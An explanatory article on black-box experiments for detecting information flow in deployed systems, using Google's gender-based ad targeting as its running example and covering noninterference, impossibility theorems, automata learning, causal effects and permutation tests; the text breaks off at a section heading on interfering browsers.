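# Black-box experiments for detecting information flow in deployed systems: what they can and cannot establish

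## What can an outside analyst see and do, and what counts as a flow of information?

A black-box information flow experiment tests whether a running computer system uses a particular piece of information. The analyst runs the experiment from outside and cannot read the system's program. She chooses some of the inputs, records some of the outputs, and tries to establish whether the information affected those outputs. Researchers developed the method in the early 2010s to study online advertising, where companies collect a lot of information about their users and reveal little about what they do with it.

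The gender setting on Google's advertising profile is a simple example. Users can view and edit their profile, and someone who changes the setting from female to male may want to know whether this changes the ads they see. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) tested this in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* with simulated users, which are fresh browsers controlled by a script. The script set the gender to female in some browsers and male in others, sent both groups to websites about employment, and collected the ads Google then showed. The ads differed between the groups, as a later section describes.

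A user who changes the gender setting on her Google account and then sees different ads cannot conclude from that alone that the setting caused the change. Anyone who reloads a news page may see new ads, because advertisers start and stop campaigns and other people's activity affects which ads are available. Google lists gender, along with age range and language, among the account details it uses to choose ads. But this does not tell a user whether the ads on a particular page depend on her gender setting, and she has no way to look it up.

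### The analyst's five conditions

The founding text on such experiments describes the outsider's position in five conditions. According to Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, the analyst

1. has neither the system's program nor a model of it;
2. cannot see the system's internal state or set it directly;
3. knows and controls only part of the environment in which the system runs;
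4. sees some of the system's outputs;
5. controls some of the system's inputs.

In the gender case, the program is Google's ad-selection software, and the internal state is whatever Google has stored about this browser and everyone else's. The environment includes the advertisers, the websites and the other users. The analyst sees the ads in her own browsers, but not those in other people's browsers or the messages between Google and its advertisers. She controls the gender setting, which sites her browsers visit and when they visit them.

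The study of information flow in computer security grew out of a demand for military computers that would keep classified material from users without clearance, and most of its techniques assume the analyst has some control over how the system is built. In the advertising case, the analyst sides with the person whose data the system collects, and the operator may not want to help the analyst.

### Noninterference, with one gender setting and two ads

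The older field nevertheless supplies the definition of information flow. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) modelled a secure system as an abstract machine and stated the requirement now known as noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if deleting all of the first group's commands would not change what the second group sees. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) restated this for a machine with states, actions and outputs, and explained that information flows from one party to another exactly when the first party's actions change the system's behaviour as the second party perceives it.

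Tschantz and colleagues model a system as a machine that, at each step, receives an input, moves to a new state and gives an output that depends on that state. Inputs and outputs each have a high part and a low part. These labels come from military clearance levels, but here they depend only on what the analyst wants to study. The high input, H, is the information whose influence she is investigating, and the low output, L, is where she looks for signs of that influence. The same person can use both, for example by filling in the gender field on a form, which is high, and then viewing the space where an ad appears, which is low. Every other input, such as the request for a page, is low.

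Write low(i) for what remains of an input sequence i after deletion of the high inputs, q(i) for the outputs that the system q gives in response, and low(q(i)) for the low part of those outputs. The system has noninterference from H to L if, for all input sequences i₁ and i₂,

low(i₁) = low(i₂) implies low(q(i₁)) = low(q(i₂)).

Two runs that differ only in their high inputs must look the same on the low side. If the condition fails for even one pair of sequences, the system has interference from H to L, which is what "a flow of information from H to L" means from here on. (Readers who consult the 2014 text will find the two letters swapped in the wording of the definition. The formula is right, and the theorems run from H to L.)

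Goguen and Meseguer's deletion test is equivalent to this comparison of two runs, provided that "no high input" is itself an allowed input. If deleting the high inputs never changes the low outputs, then two runs with the same low inputs must have the same low outputs, because both match the run with no high inputs. Conversely, if runs with the same low inputs always have the same low outputs, then deleting the high inputs cannot change the low outputs, because the run without them is one of the runs compared.

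In this example, a server holds two ads, A and B. Two simulated users, one set to female and one to male, each request a page twice, so their low inputs agree. The table gives five rules the server might use to choose ads.

| Rule for choosing the ad | Ads if female | Ads if male | Flow from H to L? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B in turn | AB | AB | No |
| B for female, A for male | BB | AA | Yes |
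| A fair coin at each request | AA, AB, BA, BB: 0.25 each | AA, AB, BA, BB: 0.25 each | No |
| A with probability 0.5 if female, 0.6 if male | AA, AB, BA, BB: 0.25 each | AA 0.36, AB 0.24, BA 0.24, BB 0.16 | Yes |
| A fair coin at each request if female, one coin for both requests if male | AA, AB, BA, BB: 0.25 each | AA 0.5, BB 0.5 | Yes |

The first two rows follow from the definition above. Under the second rule, a single pair of runs is enough to show interference. Noninterference is harder to show because it covers every possible sequence, however long. For example, a server could alternate between A and B for the first hundred requests and then start using the gender setting. Comparisons of a hundred requests or fewer would not detect this interference.

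Once the server tosses coins, comparing two outputs no longer works. Under each of the last three rules the two users would see different pairs of ads three times in four, whether or not the server consults the setting. Tschantz and colleagues therefore give a probabilistic version of the definition, which compares probabilities in place of outputs. Let Q(i) be the probability distribution over output sequences, given the inputs i. To obtain low(Q(i)), give each sequence of low outputs the total probability of all the full output sequences that contain it. The system has probabilistic noninterference from H to L if, for all i₁ and i₂,

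low(i₁) = low(i₂) implies low(Q(i₁)) = low(Q(i₂)).

The third rule satisfies this, but the fourth does not. The fifth rule shows why the distribution has to cover whole sequences of ads. Under that rule, each user's first ad is A half the time, and so is the second, but the male user never sees one of each.

Under this definition, any difference in the output probabilities counts as interference, however small. A server that picked A with probability 0.5 for women and 0.5001 for men would have interference, though hardly anyone would care and few experiments could detect it. The definition also does not separate blameworthy flows from innocent ones. A flow from gender to ads may be innocent, and Datta and colleagues observe that many people would be comfortable with men and women receiving different clothing ads.

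The analyst also needs to choose the high input with care, because a gender setting is not the same as a person's gender. Google's *About demographic targeting*, a help page for advertisers, gives the example of Sarah, who likes gardening and visits gardening sites with mostly female readers. Google may place her browser in the "female" category based only on those visits when she is signed out, and may use the gender in her settings when she is signed in. An experiment that changes only the setting can test whether Google uses that setting, but not whether it infers gender from browsing.

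### Why a single run cannot show a flow

An auditor can check many security rules against the record of one run. For example, Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009) describes a rule that a system may not write to the network after reading from a file. The auditor can check this by searching the log for a read followed by a write. One run is not enough to check noninterference, because whether that run is acceptable depends on what other runs the system can produce. Clarkson and Schneider call requirements on whole sets of runs hyperproperties.

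Suppose the log shows one simulated user, set to female, who saw B twice. A server following the second rule in the table would produce that log, and so would a server that shows B to everybody. Information flows in the first server but not in the second, and the analyst cannot tell them apart without knowing what a male user would have seen. Finkbeiner's overview, *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025), likewise groups information flow with knowledge and robustness as matters that individual executions cannot settle. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty, but they note that the field has no universally accepted definition from which to prove that all such policies must be.

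### Program analysis, testing, monitoring and experimenting

If the evidence has to come from comparing runs, much depends on which runs the analyst can produce. Program analysis avoids this problem by working on the code, using techniques such as type systems, model checking, and instrumentation that tracks sensitive values as the program runs. All of these require reading or modifying the program, which Google's engineers can do but an outsider cannot. The slides of *Privacy through Accountability*, which present joint work with three of the 2014 report's four authors, cover both situations, with black-box experiments on Google's advertising system for oversight from outside and white-box analysis of Bing's for oversight from inside.

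As Tschantz and colleagues use the term, testing treats the program as a black box but assumes total control over it. Most importantly, the tester can reset the program to the same starting state before each run. A tester could run the two-ad server with the setting at female, reset it, and run it again at male with everything else equal. If the server uses no randomness, any difference in the ads is then a violation of noninterference by definition. Some older black-box tools get this control by copying the program into a virtual machine, so they need access to the program even though they never analyse it. Nobody outside Google has this kind of control over Google's advertising system. An analyst can clear her own browser, but the advertising system keeps its own state, which her interactions have already changed.

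Monitoring is the other extreme, in which the analyst watches the system but supplies no inputs. She might collect the ads that real women and men receive, but those people differ in many ways besides the gender entered on a settings page. Tschantz and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that no monitor can detect information flows. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties (Extended Version)* (2019) proves a related result, that many requirements of the form "for every run there is another run such that..." cannot be checked by any monitor.

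The five conditions fit none of these. The analyst has more power than a monitor because she can set the gender herself, but less than a tester because she cannot reset the system. Tschantz and colleagues call this position experimenting. Rushby had already described a user who performs an action and observes the output as conducting an experiment to learn what other users did before.

### Sound and complete methods

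A method for detecting flows is sound if every flow it reports exists, and complete if it never misses a flow. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a method that never reports a flow is sound and one that reports a flow in every system is complete.

The obvious procedure for the two-ad server is to run one female user and one male user and report a flow if their ads differ. This procedure is not sound, because under the fair-coin rule it reports a flow three times in four, and every such report is false. It is also not complete, because it detects no flow in the server that waits a hundred requests before consulting the setting.

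An analyst who wants to certify that a system has no flow needs a method that is sound for noninterference, meaning that its verdict of "no flow" is never false. Under the five conditions, as the next section explains, any method that ever reports flow can be wrong when it does, and so can any method that ever reports no flow. Experimenters therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. Datta and colleagues do not claim to find every effect, but they state that if their technique detects one, it exists with high likelihood. They attach a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no effect.

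### The composite system

The definition compares runs with identical low inputs, but in the gender case the analyst cannot see most of those inputs. Advertisers supply many of them. According to Google, an advertiser can exclude a gender from a campaign, or show ads to everyone and bid higher or lower for one group. If the female and male browsers receive different ads, the analyst cannot check that the advertisers' instructions were the same in both runs.

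Tschantz and colleagues consider several ways around this. The analyst could count the advertisers' inputs as high, but a positive answer would be of little interest because everyone already knows that advertisers influence ads. She can't remove those inputs because she lacks that control over Google. But she can choose where to draw the boundary of the system. If she studies Google and its advertisers together, the instructions that pass between them become internal messages, on which the definition places no condition. The resulting composite system includes the platform and the advertisers, websites and other users it interacts with, all treated as one black box. Datta and colleagues draw the boundary the same way, leaving only their own simulated users outside it.

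The wider boundary changes what a positive result means. Suppose the two-ad server passes the gender setting to the advertisers but chooses the ad only by the higher bid. The advertiser behind A bids three cents for men and one cent for women, while the advertiser behind B bids two cents for everybody. For any fixed pair of bids, the server shows the same ad to both users, so the server alone has noninterference from the gender setting to the ad, but the composite system does not, because men see A and women see B. An experiment from outside detects the flow in the composite system but cannot distinguish this arrangement from one in which the server itself picks ads by gender.

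The wider boundary also does not let the analyst reset the system. After a run with the gender setting at female, Google has recorded her visits and the advertisers may have spent part of their budgets, so the run with the setting at male starts from that changed state.

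## Why can no outside experiment give a certain answer?

An analyst who cannot reset a system gets only one run of it. She may simulate hundreds of users, but they all send their requests to the same composite system. A visit with the gender setting at female and a later visit with it at male are parts of the same run, whereas interference is defined by comparing two runs from the same starting state.

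Tschantz and colleagues proved that if a black-box analysis reports interference for one system, it would report the same for some system without interference (Theorem 1), and that if it reports noninterference, it would report the same for some system with interference (Theorem 2). Both proofs take the record that led to the verdict and construct a second system that would have produced the same record, but for which the verdict is false.

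A small example is enough to follow both proofs. A server shows a blank page until somebody makes a request. An analyst sends a request with gender set to female and sees ad A, then sends one with gender set to male and sees ad B. The server might be choosing ads by gender, or it might be alternating between A and B regardless of gender.

### Theorem 1: a machine that plays back the record

The proofs use the machine model from the previous section. The output depends only on the machine's current state, so the machine gives one output before it receives any input, and a run with k inputs has k + 1 outputs. In the example, the run with two requests has the outputs blank, A and B.

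To prove Theorem 1, suppose an analysis reports interference after sending the inputs i₁, ..., iₖ to some system and receiving the outputs o₁, ..., oₖ₊₁.

1. Build a new machine with k + 1 states, numbered in order, which starts in state 1.
2. Let the machine give output o₁ in state 1, o₂ in state 2, and so on up to oₖ₊₁ in the last state.
3. Let every input, whatever it is, move the machine to the next state. Once it reaches the last state, it stays there.
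4. The inputs have no effect on the path through the states, so any two input sequences of the same length produce the same outputs. The machine therefore has noninterference.
5. If the analysis sends i₁, ..., iₖ to this machine, it receives o₁, ..., oₖ₊₁, exactly as before.
6. The analysis has nothing to go on except inputs and outputs, so it reports interference again, and this time the report is false.

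An analyst who chooses each input based on the previous output does no better. The two systems give the same output at every step, so she chooses the same next input for both.

In the example, the playback machine has three states, which show the blank page, A and B. It would have shown A and then B to two women, to two men, or to a man followed by a woman. The analyst who reported a flow from gender to ads would have reported one for this machine too.

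If the analyst continues the experiment, alternating between female and male for a hundred requests, and sees A for female and B for male every time, she has ruled out the three-state machine, which would have shown B from the second request onwards. But a playback machine with 101 states fits the longer record. Although a longer experiment could rule out any particular playback machine, she has to stop before she can report anything, and whenever she stops, some playback machine fits everything she has seen.

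### Theorem 2: a machine with an untried first input

Theorem 2 requires at least two possible high inputs and at least two possible low outputs, a condition that any case worth investigating meets. If the gender field accepted only one value, two runs with the same low inputs would be the same run, and no system could have interference. Interference would also be impossible if the ad space could only ever hold one ad. In either case, a method that always answered "no flow" would be right.

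Suppose an analysis reports noninterference after sending inputs i₁, ..., iₖ to a system and receiving outputs o₁, ..., oₖ₊₁. We can copy the system and add two states, a new starting state and a trap. The new starting state outputs o₁, as the original did. If the first input is i₁, the copy enters the state the original would have entered and behaves like the original from then on. If the first input is anything else, the copy enters the trap, stays there whatever it receives, and gives an output whose low part differs from the low part of o₂.

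This copy has interference. Because there are two high inputs, some other first input has the same low part as i₁ but a different high part. Because there are two low outputs, the trap can produce a different low output from the original's. One run that starts with i₁ and another that starts with that other input therefore have the same low inputs but different low outputs. But the analysis sent i₁ first, so it received the same outputs as from the original system and wrongly reports noninterference.

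In the example, the analyst who saw A and then B concluded that the server alternates between the two ads. A different server could have produced the same record. It shows everyone A and then B if the gender on the first request it receives is set to female, but only B if it is set to male. The analyst never learns about the second behavior because her first request had the gender set to female, and a system has only one first request.

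The table compares three servers that fit her record. Each pair of letters gives the ads for two requests in a row.

| Server | Female, male (the run she made) | Male, female | Two female | Two male | Flow from gender to ads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses by gender | AB | BA | AA | BB | Yes |
| Plays back A, then B | AB | AB | AB | AB | No |
| Has a trap for a male first request | AB | BB | AB | BB | Yes |

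She could distinguish these servers only by the ads in the last three columns, which she can no longer collect.

None of these servers is especially strange. A playback machine for two requests behaves like any server that rotates its ads. The server with the trap resembles a platform that assigns a visitor to a category on the first visit and ignores later changes to the settings.

### What the theorems assume

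Both proofs use only deterministic machines, so the difficulty would remain even if Google's advertising system used no randomness. Deterministic systems are a special case of randomized ones, so a method that is unsound for deterministic systems is also unsound for the wider class.

Tschantz and colleagues also point out that both theorems hold even if the analyst can observe every input and output. She could read every message between Google and its advertisers and still be unable to tell a server that uses the gender setting from a playback machine. Drawing the boundary around the composite system solves the problem of unseen inputs from advertisers, but it does not make the analysis sound. The proofs need only the first two of the analyst's five conditions, which are that she has no model of the program and that she can neither see nor set the internal state.

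The only method that the theorems leave free of false verdicts is one that never gives a verdict.

### Monitors face the same problem

Before 2014, several researchers had shown that a passive monitor cannot detect information flows. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, McLean (1994) showed that a system that meets an information flow requirement can stop meeting it after losing some of its possible traces, where a trace is the record of one run. McLean credited Jim Gray with first pointing this out. It means that these requirements cannot be checked one trace at a time. If they could, the system would still meet them after losing traces, because all the remaining ones would already have passed.

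His argument carries over to ads. Suppose a server may show ad A or ad B to any visitor, woman or man. Someone who sees only the ad learns nothing about the visitor's gender. Now suppose a second server shows only A to women and only B to men. Every run of the second server is also possible on the first, but on the second the ad reveals the visitor's gender. Both servers can show ad A to a woman, so a monitor that observes this has no basis for accepting one server and rejecting the other.

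*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) reached a similar conclusion for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. These mechanisms include firewalls and most of the protections built into operating systems. They can only enforce rules that a single run can break at a definite moment. Whether information flows depends on other possible runs too, so no mechanism of this type can enforce exactly the absence of information flow. Tschantz and colleagues also cite *Safety versus Secrecy* (Volpano, 1999) for the result that monitors cannot detect flows.

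Schneider adds that monitors claimed to prevent information flow do so by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, a monitor could stop a program from sending any message after it reads a private file. This keeps the file's contents from leaking but also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

Theorems 1 and 2 extend these results to an experimenter, who can choose inputs. Like a monitor, she sees only one run. Her run may be much more informative because she designed it, while the monitor's was produced by other people, but neither has evidence about any other run.

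### What a reset adds

If the analyst could return the server to its starting state, Theorem 1 would no longer apply to deterministic systems. If a female run and a male run start from the same state with everything else equal, any difference in the ads is interference by definition. A playback machine could not produce such a difference, because it would replay the same ads after the reset.

The reset has to cover the whole composite system, including the advertisers' budgets. If the system uses randomness, even a perfect reset does not make a single pair of runs conclusive. A server that chooses between two ads by a fair coin toss at each request would show different ads in the two runs half the time. The tester can estimate the probabilities more closely by repeating both runs, but no number of repetitions gives her proof.

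A reset does much less for someone who wants to prove noninterference. The server that waits a hundred requests before using the gender setting passes every test of a hundred requests or fewer, however often the tester resets it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives a simpler example. A student receives a box with a light and two buttons, labelled 0 and 1. In an hour of experiments, button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A second machine does the same unless somebody presses button 1 four times in a row. Without a known upper limit on the number of states inside the box, the student can never be sure which machine it is.

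A known limit on the number of states makes a proof possible for deterministic systems. Suppose two copies of a system with n states receive the same low inputs and possibly different high inputs. The copies can be in n² possible pairs of states. If some input sequences make the low outputs differ, the shortest ones never take the copies through the same pair twice, since the tester could cut out the inputs between the two occurrences and get the same difference sooner. Any interference must therefore show up within n² − 1 inputs. A tester who has a reset, knows n, and compares all sequences up to that length without finding a difference has proved noninterference.

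For a server with ten states, two gender values and one kind of page request, the longest sequences to test have 99 requests, and there are about 6 × 10²⁹ of them.

Cleverer testing cannot always avoid the need for this many requests. A server could work like a combination lock, showing A until it receives one particular series of thirty gender settings and then showing B. A wrong setting sends it back to the beginning. The server needs only 31 states, one for each stage of progress. But there are more than a billion possible combinations, the tester learns from seeing A only that the lock is still closed, and each request can complete at most one combination. In the worst case, she has to make over a billion requests to find the flow. Nobody outside Google knows a useful upper limit on the number of states in its advertising system, but it has far more than 31.

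### Learning a machine without a reset

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, described thought experiments in which the experimenter sends inputs to a machine and watches its outputs but may not open it. He proved that there is a machine for which no experiment can determine which state it started in, even though, for any two of its states, some experiment can tell them apart. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland's computer science department, compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which measuring an electron's position disturbs its velocity.

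The same thing can happen with ads. Suppose a server shows a blank page at first and may have started in any of three states, X, Y or Z. The first request determines the ad, and the server shows that ad forever after.

| Starting state | Ad if the first request is female | Ad if the first request is male | Flow from gender to ads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | A | No |
| Y | A | B | Yes |
| Z | B | B | No |

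A male first request would separate X from Y, and a female first request would separate Y from Z, but the analyst can make only one first request. If the server started in Y, a female request returns A, which does not exclude X, and a male request returns B, which does not exclude Z. She could know this whole table, which is a complete model of the server, and still be unable to find out whether the server she is testing uses gender. So a model is not always enough if the analyst cannot also see or set the state.

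But Moore also proved that if every two states of a machine are distinguishable, an experiment can determine which state the machine ends in. In the example, the analyst who has seen A knows the server's present state and that it will go on showing A, but she doesn't know how it reached that state.

Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, used this kind of knowledge in place of a reset. A homing sequence is a series of inputs whose outputs reveal which state the machine has reached. If a server is known to have two states and to alternate between showing A and B, a single request is a homing sequence, because a server that has just shown A must show B next. The analyst can wait until she sees A, send a female request, wait until she sees A again, and send a male request. Both requests then reach the server in the same state, as they would after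 a reset.

Rivest and Schapire's algorithm starts without a description of the machine, so it has to find a homing sequence while learning how the machine works. With probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ, it produces a correct description. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. This holds even for the combination lock because the algorithm has access to a teacher. Whenever the algorithm proposes a wrong description, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a series of inputs for which the description gives the wrong outputs. For the lock, the counterexample would contain the combination.

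An analyst of Google's ads has no such teacher, because only the operator understands the system well enough to be one. Rivest and Schapire also give algorithms that need no teacher for permutation automata, in which no input leads from two different states to the same state. The server with states X, Y and Z is not a permutation automaton, since a female request leads from both X and Y to the state that shows A. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* replaces the teacher with a random series of inputs long enough to take the machine through all its states. This is practical if random inputs reach every state fairly soon, but for the combination lock they would take about two billion requests on average.

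All these methods rely on the machine returning to earlier states, or on a guarantee that the learner has visited every state. A playback machine never returns to a state it has left. An advertising system that records each visit and spends advertisers' money as it goes may not return either. Learning how such a system behaves from now on would not show how it would have treated the first visitor if she had been a man.

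### What reading the program adds

Someone who can read the program does not have to produce the missing runs, because she can reason about every possible run at once. For this reason, Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers, which work on a representation of the program, from his impossibility result.

A black-box tester may need more than a billion requests to find the flow in the combination lock. An analyst who has the lock's table of states can instead check each pair of states that two copies could reach with the same low inputs. The lock has 31 states, so there are at most 961 pairs, which a computer can check in an instant.

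Real programs have far too many states for this, so analysts usually look for patterns in the code. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives two basic examples. A program has an explicit flow if it copies a secret value directly into a public variable. It has an implicit flow if, for example, it tests the secret and sets the public variable to 0 when the secret is even and 1 when it is odd. The public variable then holds the secret's last bit, even though no instruction copied the secret. An analysis can rule out both flows by rejecting any program that puts a secret value into a public variable, or that changes a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Researchers have proved for type systems of this kind that every program they accept has noninterference.

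Such an analysis will also reject harmless programs. For example, a program might show ad A if the visitor is female and also show ad A if the visitor is male. A simple type system rejects this program because it sets the ad inside a branch that depends on gender, though gender makes no difference to the ad. A more sophisticated analysis could recognise that this program is harmless, but no analysis can recognise every harmless program. A program that carries out some long calculation and then displays the visitor's gender has a flow only if the calculation ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary calculation ends. An automatic analysis that never wrongly certifies a program must therefore refuse to certify some programs that have no flow.

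An analyst has to be cautious in the same way when she does not know the starting state. If she has the code of the server with states X, Y and Z, she has to allow for it having started in Y, so she would report a possible flow even if it had started in X.

### Is this only the problem of induction?

The two theorems resemble the familiar philosophical point that any finite set of observations fits more than one hypothesis. Physicists cannot exclude the possibility that gravity will work differently in the future, and physics does well enough without that certainty. The hypothesis that a system is a playback machine seems to be the same sort of rival, since such a machine is designed to agree with everything observed so far.

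The objection is largely right about noninterference. Noninterference is a claim about every pair of runs, so no finite number of tests can prove it unless something limits the remaining cases. Even a tester who can reset the system has this problem, as the example of the server that waits a hundred requests shows. Tschantz and colleagues accept this limitation. Their statistical method tests only for interference, and they leave detecting noninterference to future work.

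Interference requires only that one pair of runs with different results exists. Observation can usually settle a claim of this kind, just as seeing one black swan proves that black swans exist. Under Theorem 1, an outside analyst cannot settle it, because she needs to observe a pair of runs and can produce only one of them. Tschantz and colleagues compare her to a scientist who wants to know whether a drug will kill a particular mouse. The mouse either gets the drug or does not, so the scientist never observes both outcomes.

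The proofs also identify which missing powers prevent a certain answer, which the general problem of induction does not do. Seeing more traffic or controlling more inputs would not make the analyst's reports sound. If she could reset the system, her positive reports would be sound for deterministic systems, and if she also knew a limit on the number of states, her negative reports would be too. With access to the program, she could prove noninterference in many cases without running anything. Even then, she would have to rely on some assumptions, such as that the reset restored everything that matters.

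Rival explanations are also more plausible here than in physics. A physicist has no particular reason to expect gravity to change over time, but the analyst has good reason to expect a website to show different ads at different times. She cannot dismiss the playback machine as far-fetched, but she can make it an unlikely explanation by choosing at random which requests are female and which are male. A server that shows its ads in a fixed order would seldom happen to match a long random series.

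## How does random assignment make the question answerable?

Suppose the analyst sends twenty requests and tosses a coin before each one to set the gender to female or male. She has written down in advance that she expects ad A for female and ad B for male. A playback machine fixes its twenty ads before she starts, so each toss has at best an even chance of agreeing with the next ad. The chance that all twenty agree is therefore at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If she would also have counted the reverse pattern as a success, this rises to about two in a million.

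Theorem 1 still holds, so no outside analysis can be sound for interference. After twenty matches in a row, anyone can describe a playback machine that would have shown exactly those ads, but only if they know how the tosses came out. Any particular server that ignores the setting has only a one in a million chance of matching all twenty tosses. This holds even if it uses randomness, the time of day or other people's activity to choose its ads, because none of these depends on her coin.

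### Interference as a causal effect

Experimental scientists already have methods for drawing conclusions with this kind of guarantee. To use them, Tschantz and colleagues had to show that an information flow is a causal effect in the scientists' sense. They used the definition of an effect given by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causes with structural equations.

A structural equation model is a list of variables. Some come from outside the model and have only a probability distribution. Each of the others has an equation that computes it from other variables, possibly with some randomness. The equations run in one direction, like assignments in a computer program. A very simple model of an advertising system might have three:

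- setting := female or male, depending on the user
- visits := gardening sites or other sites, depending on the user
- ad := a gardening ad if the user visits gardening sites, and another ad otherwise

Here the setting has no influence on the ad. But suppose 60% of women and 30% of men visit gardening sites, and everyone enters their own gender. Someone who only observes will find that 60% of users with the female setting see the gardening ad, compared with 30% of users with the male setting.

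Pearl represents an experiment by replacing one equation with a fixed value. If "setting := female" replaces the first line, the other two lines stay the same. The share of users who see the gardening ad is then the same as with "setting := male", which is 45% in a population that is half women. X has an effect on Y if the experimenter can change Y's probability distribution by setting X to a different value, with or without holding other variables fixed. In a real system, choosing the setting by coin toss also replaces the first equation, because the setting then depends on the coin instead of the user.

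Theorem 3 connects this to the definition of a flow. A system has probabilistic interference from H to L if and only if, for at least one fixed sequence of low inputs, the high inputs affect the low outputs.

1. Write the system as structural equations. Each state depends on the previous state and the latest inputs, and each output depends on the current state. The inputs depend on the users and on the outputs they have already seen.
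2. Replace the equations for all the inputs with a fixed sequence i. The users then have no further influence, and the only randomness left is the system's own.
3. The low outputs in this altered model have exactly the distribution low(Q(i)) from the definition of probabilistic noninterference.
4. An effect therefore exists when two input sequences with the same low part give different distributions of low outputs. This is also the definition of interference.

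Theorem 3 is close to a translation between the vocabularies of information flow and causation. Earlier researchers had also linked the two, but according to Tschantz and colleagues, they used notions of causation designed for the purpose, while Theorem 3 uses the standard one. It follows from the theorem that any valid test of independence between two random variables is also a test of noninterference when applied to randomly assigned inputs and the outputs that follow.

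The theorem requires the low inputs to stay fixed. An outsider cannot hold them fixed for Google alone, so her experiment has to test the composite system.

### What counts as one experimental unit?

An experiment needs several units that can receive different treatments. In a drug trial these are patients or mice, but on a website the analyst has to decide what counts as a unit.

Google processes the information, but treating the whole platform as the unit would give her a sample of one and nothing to compare it with.

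She could also treat each request as a unit, as in the example with twenty coin tosses. This suits a server that responds to the setting immediately, but real platforms may respond slowly. Tschantz and colleagues had one browser repeatedly visit 100 popular websites for women and another do the same with websites for men. Google's settings page took just over 30 hours to list a gender for either browser. If the analyst switched treatments at every request, most of the ads would reflect what the browser had done before the switch.

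Successive ads in one browser are also related to each other. In another test, two browsers reloaded a *Chicago Tribune* news page 200 times, once a minute. Each browser received certain kinds of ads for a while and then other kinds, as if Google were moving it between pools of ads. Many common statistical tests assume that the data come from a simple family of distributions, such as the bell curve, and Tschantz and colleagues would not assume this about Google.

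They chose the simulated user as their experimental unit. Each one has its own cookies and cache, so it stands in for a person, which is what the platform tracks. If its browser collects fifty ads, they count together as one response.

### Why the groups are comparable

With one ad and two settings, there are only four kinds of browser. A browser would receive the ad under both settings, under neither, only if set to female, or only if set to male. The analyst can't tell which kind a browser is, because each browser gets only one setting.

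Suppose she randomly chooses ten of twenty browsers to set to female and sets the other ten to male, and that all the female browsers see the ad but none of the male ones do. If the setting makes no difference, the same ten browsers would have seen the ad whatever their setting, and the draw happened to put all ten in the female group. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten browsers from twenty, so the chance of that draw is 1 in 184,756. She can reasonably conclude that the setting made a difference to at least one browser.

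The argument relies on the units being exchangeable, meaning that if the treatment has no effect, swapping labels between units would not change the probabilities of the results. Random assignment achieves this even if the browsers are not identical. One browser may start a second before the others, or Google may place it in a different pool of ads, but that browser is as likely to end up in one group as in the other. Similar browsers are still useful because they reduce noise.

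The analyst also has to avoid introducing any other difference between the groups after the assignment. If a scientist handles the treated mice more than the others to give them the drug, the handling rather than the drug may kill them. When Tschantz and colleagues tested the effect of visiting car websites, the untreated browsers waited until the treated ones had finished, and then all began collecting ads at the same time. AdFisher, the tool Datta and colleagues built to automate such experiments, runs every browser on the same machine, so location and operating system cannot differ between groups.

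The browsers do not have to be a random sample of Google's users to show that a flow exists, though a random sample would help to show that it is widespread. If Google recognised automated browsers and treated them differently from people, a flow found using those browsers would still be real, but ordinary users might never encounter it.

### The permutation test by hand

The results are rarely as clear as ten against none, so the analyst needs a way to measure how surprising they are. The permutation test, or randomization test, measures this by comparing the actual result with the results under other possible assignments. *Improving Randomization Tests under Interference Based on Power Analysis* (2022) traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1935 work.

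The analyst first chooses a test statistic s, a number that should be large if the groups differ. She lists the n responses as y, with the treated group first. The p-value is

pt(s, y) = (1/n!) × Σ I[s(y) ≤ s(π(y))],

where the sum runs over all n! ways π of reordering the list, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. In words, the p-value is the fraction of reorderings that give a statistic at least as large as the actual one.

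Suppose a script randomly chooses four of eight browsers to visit car websites, and then all eight collect ads. The treated browsers see 7, 6, 5 and 3 car ads, and the control browsers see 4, 2, 1 and 0. The means are 5.25 and 1.75, so the difference is 3.5.

Eight responses can be reordered in 8! = 40,320 ways, but the order within a group does not affect its mean, so we need to consider only the 70 ways of choosing which four browsers to treat. The table shows the four choices with the largest differences in means.

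| Treated group | Control group | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 6, 5, 4 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 4.0 |
| 7, 6, 5, 3 (actual) | 4, 2, 1, 0 | 3.5 |
| 7, 6, 5, 2 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 3.0 |
| 7, 6, 4, 3 | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 3.0 |

If the visits had no effect, each browser would have seen the same number of car ads under every assignment. The script was equally likely to pick any of the 70 assignments, and only two of them give a difference of 3.5 or more, so the chance of a difference that large would be p = 2/70, or about 0.029.

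This calculation tests only for an increase in car ads. If the analyst would have been equally interested in a decrease, she also has to count the two assignments that give the treated group the lowest numbers. This gives p = 4/70, or about 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. She needs to decide which test to use before she sees the data.

If she reports a flow only when p is at most 0.05, she will raise a false alarm in at most 5% of experiments on systems without a flow. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) states this guarantee for any threshold. The guarantee does not mean there is a 2.9% chance that the car visits had no effect, because that probability also depends on how plausible a flow was before the experiment.

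The number of browsers limits how small p can be. With four treated browsers out of eight, p cannot be less than 1/70. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an earlier study of Google's ads by Guha, Cheng and Francis compared only three browsers at a time, so no permutation test could give a p-value below 1/6.

### Browsers that affect one another

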